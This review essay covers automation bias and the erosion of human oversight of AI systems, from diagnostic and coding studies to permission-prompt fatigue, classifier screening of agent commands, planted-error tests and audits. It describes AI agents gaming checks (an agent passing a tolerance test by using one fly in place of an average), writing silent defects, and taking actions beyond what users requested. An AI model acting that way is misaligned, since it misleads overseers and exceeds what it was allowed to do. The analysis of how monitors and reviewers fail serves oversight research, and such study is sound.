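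*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals diagnosed cases with AI support. Correct support made an accurate decision ten times more likely, while incorrect support made people significantly less accurate than they were unaided. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. In an electrocardiogram study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

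Researchers have begun to test whether people also accept wrong advice when a language model gives it in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares AI-trained physicians who received some erroneous recommendations with others who received only correct ones. All of them could choose whether to use the model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggested diagnoses significantly helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and much of the gain disappeared when the model gave biased answers.

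Experience protected the radiologists somewhat, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on their AI. But Mosier's experienced pilots made more omission errors than the others, possibly because experts can use their knowledge to reject a wrong recommendation but have nothing to assess when the system omits one.

### Programmers and silent defects

AI agents that write code give the reviewer finished work that appears to run. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began by interviewing 12 regular AI users. One said that once she knew the system was doing a good job, "then I become mindless". Another said that an AI's citation of an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it".

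The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. The visible failure made the automatic tests fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. The program with the silent defect passed the tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They saw their results after the first round.

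Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Some were much harder to resolve than others. In one task, the agent had to add up gym members' charges, and it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Nine of 12 people resolved that defect. In another, the agent had to merge overlapping classes, but it also merged classes that followed one another without overlapping. Only one of 12 people resolved that defect, yet average confidence was above 4 out of 5 on both tasks.

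After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they succeeded, averaging 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones in the first round. Asking these programmers how sure they were would therefore have given a manager almost no information about whether they had missed a defect.

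Asking people how thoroughly they had checked would have been a little more useful. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. People also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 5.8 where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so it cannot all be a cause of success. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish good checking from bad.

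By following each participant's actions, the researchers could see where the checking broke down.

| What happened to the silent defect | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The participant relied on the compulsory tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Investigated a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
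| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved it | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never had the decisive evidence on the screen. (The number of confident misses is also 34, by coincidence.) Only five people had the evidence and misunderstood it, and even they may not count as strongly biased, because they did not knowingly overrule it.

The largest group doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between weak and strong bias, because these reviewers tried to verify the agent's work. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code could not reveal the refund defect. To find it, a reviewer had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the total was zero. Telling these reviewers to be more careful might only lead them to rerun the example more often.

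That may be why skill mattered. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The correlation was modest (0.34, p = 0.041), and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not predict success. This gives the practitioner claim some support, since detection was associated with ability in the underlying work rather than practice at delegating it.

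Participants recognised the defect in 31% of cases in the first round and 54% in the second. More frequent checking does not explain the improvement, since about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second involved some checking beyond the compulsory tests. After learning that he had failed a task he thought he had passed, one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Programmers at work seldom find out so quickly what they missed.

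People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly restores scrutiny and that a single success can undo this effect. They call the evidence suggestive because the first figure comes from 12 people and the second from only six.

The fall to 9% is another reason for doubt. People resolved 39% of defects when the silent defect came before the visible failure, and detection should return to about that level if the effect of a failure simply wore off. The difference between the two groups remained after adjusting for task difficulty (p = 0.020), but one group had only six people, so a few unusually careless or unlucky participants could account for much of it.

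### Judging before seeing the answer

If seeing the machine's answer leads reviewers to accept its mistakes, one remedy is to make them commit to their own answer first. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI compared with showing people explanations of its advice. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

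Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the remedy on a malfunctioning AI. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half classified each sound alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

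The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It was then right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did better than the failing AI, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. But in the last three blocks they did worse than the judging-first group did before seeing the AI's recommendations. That group's unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

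Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, the people who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the 12.5-point gap could still be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm.

The distinction between weak and strong bias helps explain the failure. Making people judge first deals with weak bias by ensuring that they have examined the evidence, but it doesn't tell them whom to believe when the machine disagrees. Suppose a physician knows that she is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the AI would be right in six out of seven disagreements at those rates, so she reasons correctly that she should usually give way,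 but she is relying on an out-of-date figure for the AI's accuracy.

She could have noticed the decline from how often she disagreed with the AI. When the AI was right 90% of the time, she would disagree with it in two or three cases out of ten. When it was always wrong, she would disagree whenever she was right, in about eight cases out of ten. Yet only 12.5% of participants mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes. Among those who had judged first, and so had the clearest view of the disagreements, the share was only a third. Participants' confidence in their own answers dropped faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants mistakenly doubted themselves rather than the AI.

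Judging first may still be useful. Participants never learned the right answers during the study and had no patient to examine. With either, a physician might have used her first judgement to discover that the AI was failing. Schlicker and colleagues add that independent assessments may help preserve diagnostic skill, though they take more time. They also suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction, because they can follow the AI's results across many patients.

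Other researchers have tried to correct people's expectations directly. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned later reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. The two groups' estimates of the AI's error rate did not differ significantly (24.4% and 20.5%). In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge in a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. They wanted physicians to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation, which is difficult because a physician who could tell which recommendations were accurate would hardly need the nudge.

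### Correct answers thrown away

Any remedy that makes people more sceptical can also make them override correct answers more often. For example, in the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right in nine cases out of ten, but participants were right in only about eight. Anyone who had accepted every recommendation would have beaten the average participant. Similarly, the 85% accurate AI would have done better alone than Dell'Acqua's recruiters did with its help.

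Doctors may also leave good advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who had a language model as well as their usual resources and 74% for those without the model, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Part of that gap may reflect how physicians questioned the model rather than unwillingness to accept its answers.

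People sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperforms them, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Training that lets people experience a machine's failures, the idea raised earlier, therefore has to teach them how often the machine fails. Someone who learns only that it can fail may stop using its good advice.

Reviewers may also treat an AI's errors differently depending on whether it was too harsh or too lenient. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI. The teachers also saw a list of the student's five answers, each labelled correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and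 the suggested 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them. Their own marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.58 points when it was labelled as the AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

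When the mark was too lenient, the average distance from the fair mark was 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for the AI, not a significant difference. A further analysis suggests that teachers corrected the AI's lenient marks more strictly because they had a lower opinion of it. This brought those marks closer to the fair one, so it was not a harmful over-correction.

The researchers explain the harsh case by saying that teachers credited the AI with more ability. This seems to conflict with their own finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both cases. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice.

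The experiment could not measure whether teachers would reject correct suggestions, because every suggested mark was wrong. A teacher who ignored the suggestion and counted the correct answers would have had a perfect score, even if she would also have ignored an AI that was right.

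## What happens to attention when approval becomes routine

A programmer who uses an AI agent may have to approve hundreds of its commands in a day. She might read the first one carefully, see that it lists the files in a folder, and approve it. The next few run tests or install a common package. Each time she approves one, the work continues and nothing bad happens, whereas refusing one stops the work, usually over a command that turns out to have been fine. After enough of this she approves by default unless something catches her eye, and the log records the same click whether or not she read the command.

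Each of these steps is plausible, but the erosion claim holds only if the programmer became less attentive because she had approved so many prompts. If she never read the prompts in the first place, approving them did not erode her attention, and measures to keep her fresh, such as breaks or shorter shifts, would do little good.

### One planted command

Claude Code is an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

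Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people handle these requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. An automated classifier that judged the same commands stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts.

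The fall from 17% to 5% fits the erosion claim, but it explains few of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as the early ones, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have got through. Some testers may have picked up the habit of clicking "approve" in earlier work, which would also be erosion, but the study can't show that.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether the number of prompts before the command was random. If it wasn't, the people who saw the command late may have included more who were already careless, since people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

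The testers also had no project of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than programmers working on their own files. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in the human reviewers doing badly. An independent repeat with programmers working on their own code would be more useful than a larger sample.

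In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, which describe what the agent intends to do. Users can evidently still say no, but rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean they caught a mistake. They may want the job done another way, whereas few people have a preference about how an agent lists files.

### What an approval rate hides

An approval rate of 97% sounds damning, but it is compatible with almost any quality of review. If p is the share of requests that are dangerous, d the reviewer's detection rate and f the share of harmless requests she refuses, then

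approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

Suppose that 2 of 1,000 commands are dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 2 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Careful but overcautious | 2 | 28 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 commands at random | Usually 0 | Usually 30 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

When dangerous requests are rare, a reviewer's approval rate depends almost entirely on how many harmless requests they refuse. A perfect reviewer therefore approves more requests than one who decides at random, and a manager who set a target for refusals would reward the wrong people.

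Comparing approval rates over time doesn't help much in judging attention. Approvals rose from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post to 97%, but the rise could have come from changes in the agent, its users or the commands that trigger a prompt. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so the remaining prompts aren't a fair sample of the agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

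Some prompts don't contain enough information for even an attentive reader to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a file called setup.py, where approval lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. A programmer who studies that prompt is in the same position as the clerk who can't see the patient's catheter. Of the 290 problem reports the paper analyses, 31 involved uninformative prompts like this one, and 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

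### The same reviewers, months later

Following the same people for longer than a session gives better evidence of erosion. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in these projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

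Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains their results. They argue that reviewers who merely had good reason to trust the agents more would have approved more often but inspected the code as closely as before. But comments don't measure how closely reviewers inspected the code, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. The agents received updates in 2025, and better code from them would produce the same pattern of more approvals, fewer comments and no new leniency towards humans. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but the two are hard to separate because they rise together for any one person.

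Reviewers may also do less per item because they have more items to review. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

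| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. If comments are any guide to careful reading, these reviewers read as much code carefully as before, but it was a smaller share of the total. In that case, halving the load might restore the earlier depth of review. A reviewer who had become less attentive would probably skim a smaller load too.

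The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, so it isn't clear that the company suffered. Perhaps the lost human review had caught few serious faults, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. He and colleagues point out that reversals miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out slower damage.

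This company adopted AI enthusiastically, and other projects may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received a human review throughout the period. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. By contrast, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans," as quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

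### Things that are hardly ever there

People can miss a rare problem even when their attention hasn't declined over time. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects in simulated baggage. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This low-prevalence effect differs from the vigilance decrement because the image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on.

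*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professional searchers did not reliably differ from novices. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking research in which searchers also looked at fewer objects when targets were rare.

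It can be sensible for a searcher to demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bags contain a weapon, and she misses 7% of the weapons and raises a false alarm on 7% of the harmless bags, or 693 of them. If she raises her threshold until she misses 30% of the weapons, her false alarms fall to about 0.76% of the harmless bags, or about 75. This calculation uses the standard model, in which the evidence from each kind of bag follows a bell curve.

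| Searcher's threshold | Weapons missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suited to common targets | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| Suited to rare targets | 30 | 75 | 105 |

The searcher makes far fewer mistakes with the higher threshold. It is the worse choice only if missing a weapon is more than about 27 times as bad as a false alarm, which is surely true at an airport. But she has to deal with false alarms all day and may never learn that she missed a weapon.

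Anthropic planted one dangerous command among dozens of harmless prompts, so its rarity alone could have made people less likely to catch it from the start. Rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because miss rates in laboratory searches are more often 30% or 40% than the 86% here, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

One of Caruso and colleagues' results does support the strong version of the erosion claim, in which each harmless approval teaches the reviewer that checking was unnecessary. The shift towards answering "nothing there" was larger in studies that told searchers after every image whether they were right. Because targets were rare, this feedback mostly confirmed that an empty image was empty. A programmer gets similar feedback whenever she approves a command and nothing breaks. However, the comparison is mostly between different studies, and smaller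 studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that some weaker results were never published.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospitals have decades of experience with prompts that people click away. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and clinicians override between 49% and 96% of these alerts, depending on the study. Trusting machines too much can't explain both this habit and the programmer's habit of accepting the machine's requests, because clinicians who override an alert are rejecting the machine's advice. In both cases, the click lets people get on with their work.

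An override rate is as uninformative as an approval rate. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* cites an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014, about 5.5 million of them wrongly. By that estimate, roughly nine out of ten dismissals were right. The wrong ones still led to an estimated 196,600 cases of harm from drugs, so habitually dismissing alerts can be dangerous at that scale even when most dismissals are right.

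The evidence on whether responses decline over time is mixed. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for drug-allergy alerts at two large academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. That is a small change over nine years, and the alerts themselves may have become less relevant. Ancker and colleagues cite a steeper decline in responses to alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, from about 50% to 35% in 36 weeks.

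They then looked for such a decline in their own data, which covered 112 primary care clinicians and more than a million reminders about matters such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Responses to newly introduced reminders did not fall over time, although only six were new enough to test. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. But with each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. This may not be fatigue, because a doctor who has already discussed a flu vaccine with a patient has good reason to dismiss the next reminder about it.

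Clinicians' own accounts sound more like a gradual loss of attention. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described reading an alert the first time and afterwards just knowing that it wasn't relevant. Another compared dismissing alerts to a game of "whack-a-mole". Some broke the habit when they changed roles or made an error. Similarly, a visible failure seemed to make the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* more careful for a while. But people may misremember how carefully they used to read, and records such as Ancker and colleagues' show only what clinicians clicked.

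### A second pair of eyes

If one reviewer is inattentive, an organisation can add another. Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The rate was 29% lower with double checks, but the researchers doubted whether a difference of less than one error per 1,000 medicines mattered clinically. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a study of a hospital that switched from two checkers to one. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, but with so few errors the study was unlikely to detect a difference.

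A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double checks lower error rates. Most of the comparative studies had not established whether the nurses checked independently. Independence matters because a second nurse who hears "ten milligrams, right?" and nods adds little beyond a signature. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* similarly points out that a completed double check in hospital records doesn't mean that two people thought about the dose.

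A checker may also do less because another checker is there. In a flight simulation published in 2000, Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at avoiding automation errors. Dietlind Cymek and her colleagues found that people who shared a monitoring or inspection task with a human or robot partner checked less, or found fewer faults, than people working alone.

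The second checker does harm only if this loss is large. Suppose one person alone catches 60% of errors. Two people who each catch 60% independently would together catch 84%. If sharing the task lowers each person's rate to 40%, they still catch 64% together. They do worse than the single checker only if each falls below about 37%. These figures overstate what two people catch if both tend to miss the same errors, as they would if both saw the same uninformative prompt.

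### From tired reviewers to trained machines

Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor review can also make the AI system worse. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. If tired users approve plans because they read smoothly, training may reward readability over soundness. The next version would then give users less reason to look closely, and their approvals would become even less informative. This could happen without any developer intending it. The danger is plausible, but theirs is a position paper and does not measure such a loop in a working system.

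They also address the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they come up, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their slogan that oversight degrades the overseer covers skill as well as attention. As a claim about attention alone, it overstates the evidence, because the clearest decline in attention comes from a single company's study and the field data could also reflect better machines or heavier workloads.

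One of their recommendations is that organisations separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the output is approved. This is awkward for the practitioner claim, because the programmer at the start of this section wants the agent to finish her task. She knows more about her project than an outside reviewer would, but she also has more reason to click "approve".

### Asking less often

The simplest remedy is to send people fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that asks a reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. The second may be less safe even though it checks more actions, because after 300 harmless requests the reviewer may approve a malicious one without reading it. In this view, every unnecessary question uses up some of the attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous action. The paper supports this idea with mathematical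 modelling and does not test it on people.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking users for permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. For the second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

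| Group | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions approved when asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decided on every action | 18 | 40% |
| Model screened first | 10 | 46% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 67% |

Cutting the number of prompts did not make people more careful. In the group with the screening model, seven in ten prompts concerned something the user hadn't asked for, and people still approved nearly half of those. People who wrote their own rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, which put off the decision, and then usually said yes (67%). That 67% is less reliable than the other figures because Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, and they saw only the excessive actions that their rules hadn't already settled.

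Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is hardly a failure of oversight. Without that action, the three approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order. The whole session took about 11 minutes, so a shorter list had little fatigue to relieve. Fewer prompts may still help someone who faces 500 a day. But Yan's results suggest that an inattentive or agreeable person won't start refusing just because the questions become more important.

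### Planting errors

Seeded errors are known mistakes that someone puts into work to measure or sustain attention. Airports use them in a system called Threat Image Projection, in which the X-ray machine adds an image of a gun or explosive to the scan of a real traveller's bag. If the screener spots it, the screen immediately shows that it was planted. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

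Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting targets helps people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. The researchers then added 50 displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones. For some students, all 50 contained a T, and for the others, half did. Both versions helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without a significant rise in false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the planted targets helped by making Ts seem more common, rather than through the feedback itself.

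When students searched for both T and O, they improved mainly on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that they looked more readily at objects resembling that letter but didn't inspect more objects overall. By analogy, a programmer who keeps meeting planted file deletions might get better at spotting deletions but not at noticing that the agent is about to publish a password. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases led to no more cancer detections than having two people screen the images.

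In the earlier hospital example, the reviewer missed 42 or 43 of the improved system's 50 errors in 10,000 outputs. Planting another 50 errors would bring the error rate she sees back to about 1%. If that restored her detection rate to 60%, she would miss only 20 of the real errors. Planting errors would work only if they resembled the real ones, and the hospital would need a reliable way to withdraw any planted ones she missed before they reached a patient.

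Planted errors also make it possible to estimate the detection rate, which can't be done from approval records. The estimate is rough, because catching 30 of 50 planted errors is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 74%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when someone needs a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

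### Letting a machine look first

An automated screen can increase the share of dangerous requests among those a person reviews. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, and a classifier flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the harmless ones. A person who reviews only the flagged commands sees about 49, of which nine are dangerous. That is nearly one in five, compared with one in 1,000 if she reviewed every command. However, the classifier misses one dangerous command, which goes ahead without review.

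The 89% comes from Anthropic's study with the testers, and the 0.4% comes from an earlier test on its employees' everyday use of Claude Code. In the earlier test, the classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions, so the 89% can't be assumed to hold everywhere. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

An organisation could instead have a person check everything the classifier lets through. In the example, she would face 9,951 commands, only one of them dangerous, which is about the worst case for a human searcher. Judging by Anthropic's figures, she would probably miss it. Testers stopped only six of the 116 planted commands that the classifier let through, compared with 137 of the 937 it caught, so they did worse on the commands where they were most needed. A person in that position adds little unless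 she knows something about the work that isn't available to the classifier, and these testers were working on somebody else's code.

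## What audits and compliance records can and cannot detect

An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are paying attention usually looks at its records first. How much an auditor learns from those records depends on how closely they match what people did.

### Auditing the sepsis alerts

Suppose an auditor visits the hospital where a clerk approves sepsis alerts. A routine audit might go like this.

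| Stage | What the auditor does | Where the record can part from the practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | Adopts the rule that a trained reviewer must approve every alert | The rule requires approval but not examination |
| Sample | Draws 200 alerts from the past six months | The log omits patients whom the system failed to flag |
| Tests | Checks that each alert has an approval and a time | The clerk may have clicked without reading |
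| Evidence | Collects the log, training certificates and the manager's account | Phone calls and workarounds leave no trace |
| Findings | Reports that six approvals lack a name | Missing names are much easier to prove than poor judgement |
| Follow-up | Confirms a year later that the software demands a name | The hospital has closed the finding but may catch no more errors |

The auditor could do all this competently and learn almost nothing about the clerk's detection rate. To measure that, she would need a harder test, such as having a doctor compare each sampled alert with the patient's chart, and a bigger sample. In the earlier example, the reviewer of the improved system let through 42 or 43 errors in 10,000 outputs. A random sample of 200 approved outputs would contain none of those errors about 43% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need about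 700 outputs, and at ten minutes a chart the doctor would spend nearly 120 hours on them. Finding no errors in 200 outputs would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, or 150 errors in 10,000.

She could find errors faster by picking patients who got worse after an alert, but she couldn't use that sample to estimate the overall error rate. To learn about omission errors, she would have to sample patients who had no alert. Interviews would help with work that leaves no record, such as phone calls between nurses and doctors about alerts from Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University Hospital.

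AI agents produce far more detailed records than the clerk does, but those records can be slow to audit. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and an auditor would have had to read a 7,230-word log to check the answer to one trivia question. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

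An audit's result can depend on whether it tests the answer or the method, so the choice of criteria matters as much as the amount of evidence. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed tolerance and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

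### Evidence of effort

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, studied how auditing spread from company accounts to British hospitals, schools and universities in the 1980s and 1990s. In his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, he argued that auditors can't watch all this work directly, so they examine each organisation's own controls. Organisations respond by building controls that are easy to examine.

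Power thought audits could go wrong in two ways. In decoupling, an office produces the paperwork while everyone else carries on as before. A hospital clerk's approvals, for example, might satisfy the auditor but make no difference on the ward. In colonisation, people reshape the work itself to suit the audit. Nurses might spend so long justifying the alerts they override that they have less time to examine patients. In both cases, managers and the public may take comfort from the audit. Power described how institutions tend to behave, but he did not measure how often audits fail in these ways.

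Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, suggest why it might happen often. They distinguish "safety work", activities mainly intended to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. Because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure, organizations rely on evidence of safety work instead. For the sepsis alerts, the number of reviews the clerk completes is evidence of safety work, while the number of harmful errors she stops would be evidence of the safety of work. The hospital gets the first number for free but would have to pay doctors to find out the second.

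Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds: social (affirming that safety matters), demonstrated (proving it to outsiders), administrative (setting and following rules) and physical (changing the work environment). Only physical safety work directly alters the conditions that hurt people. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on the other three. They found physical safety work difficult to do within their organisations, and often couldn't state an objective for their tasks. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, objects to the whole scheme, arguing that safety is about helping people tackle risk, which none of the four categories describes.

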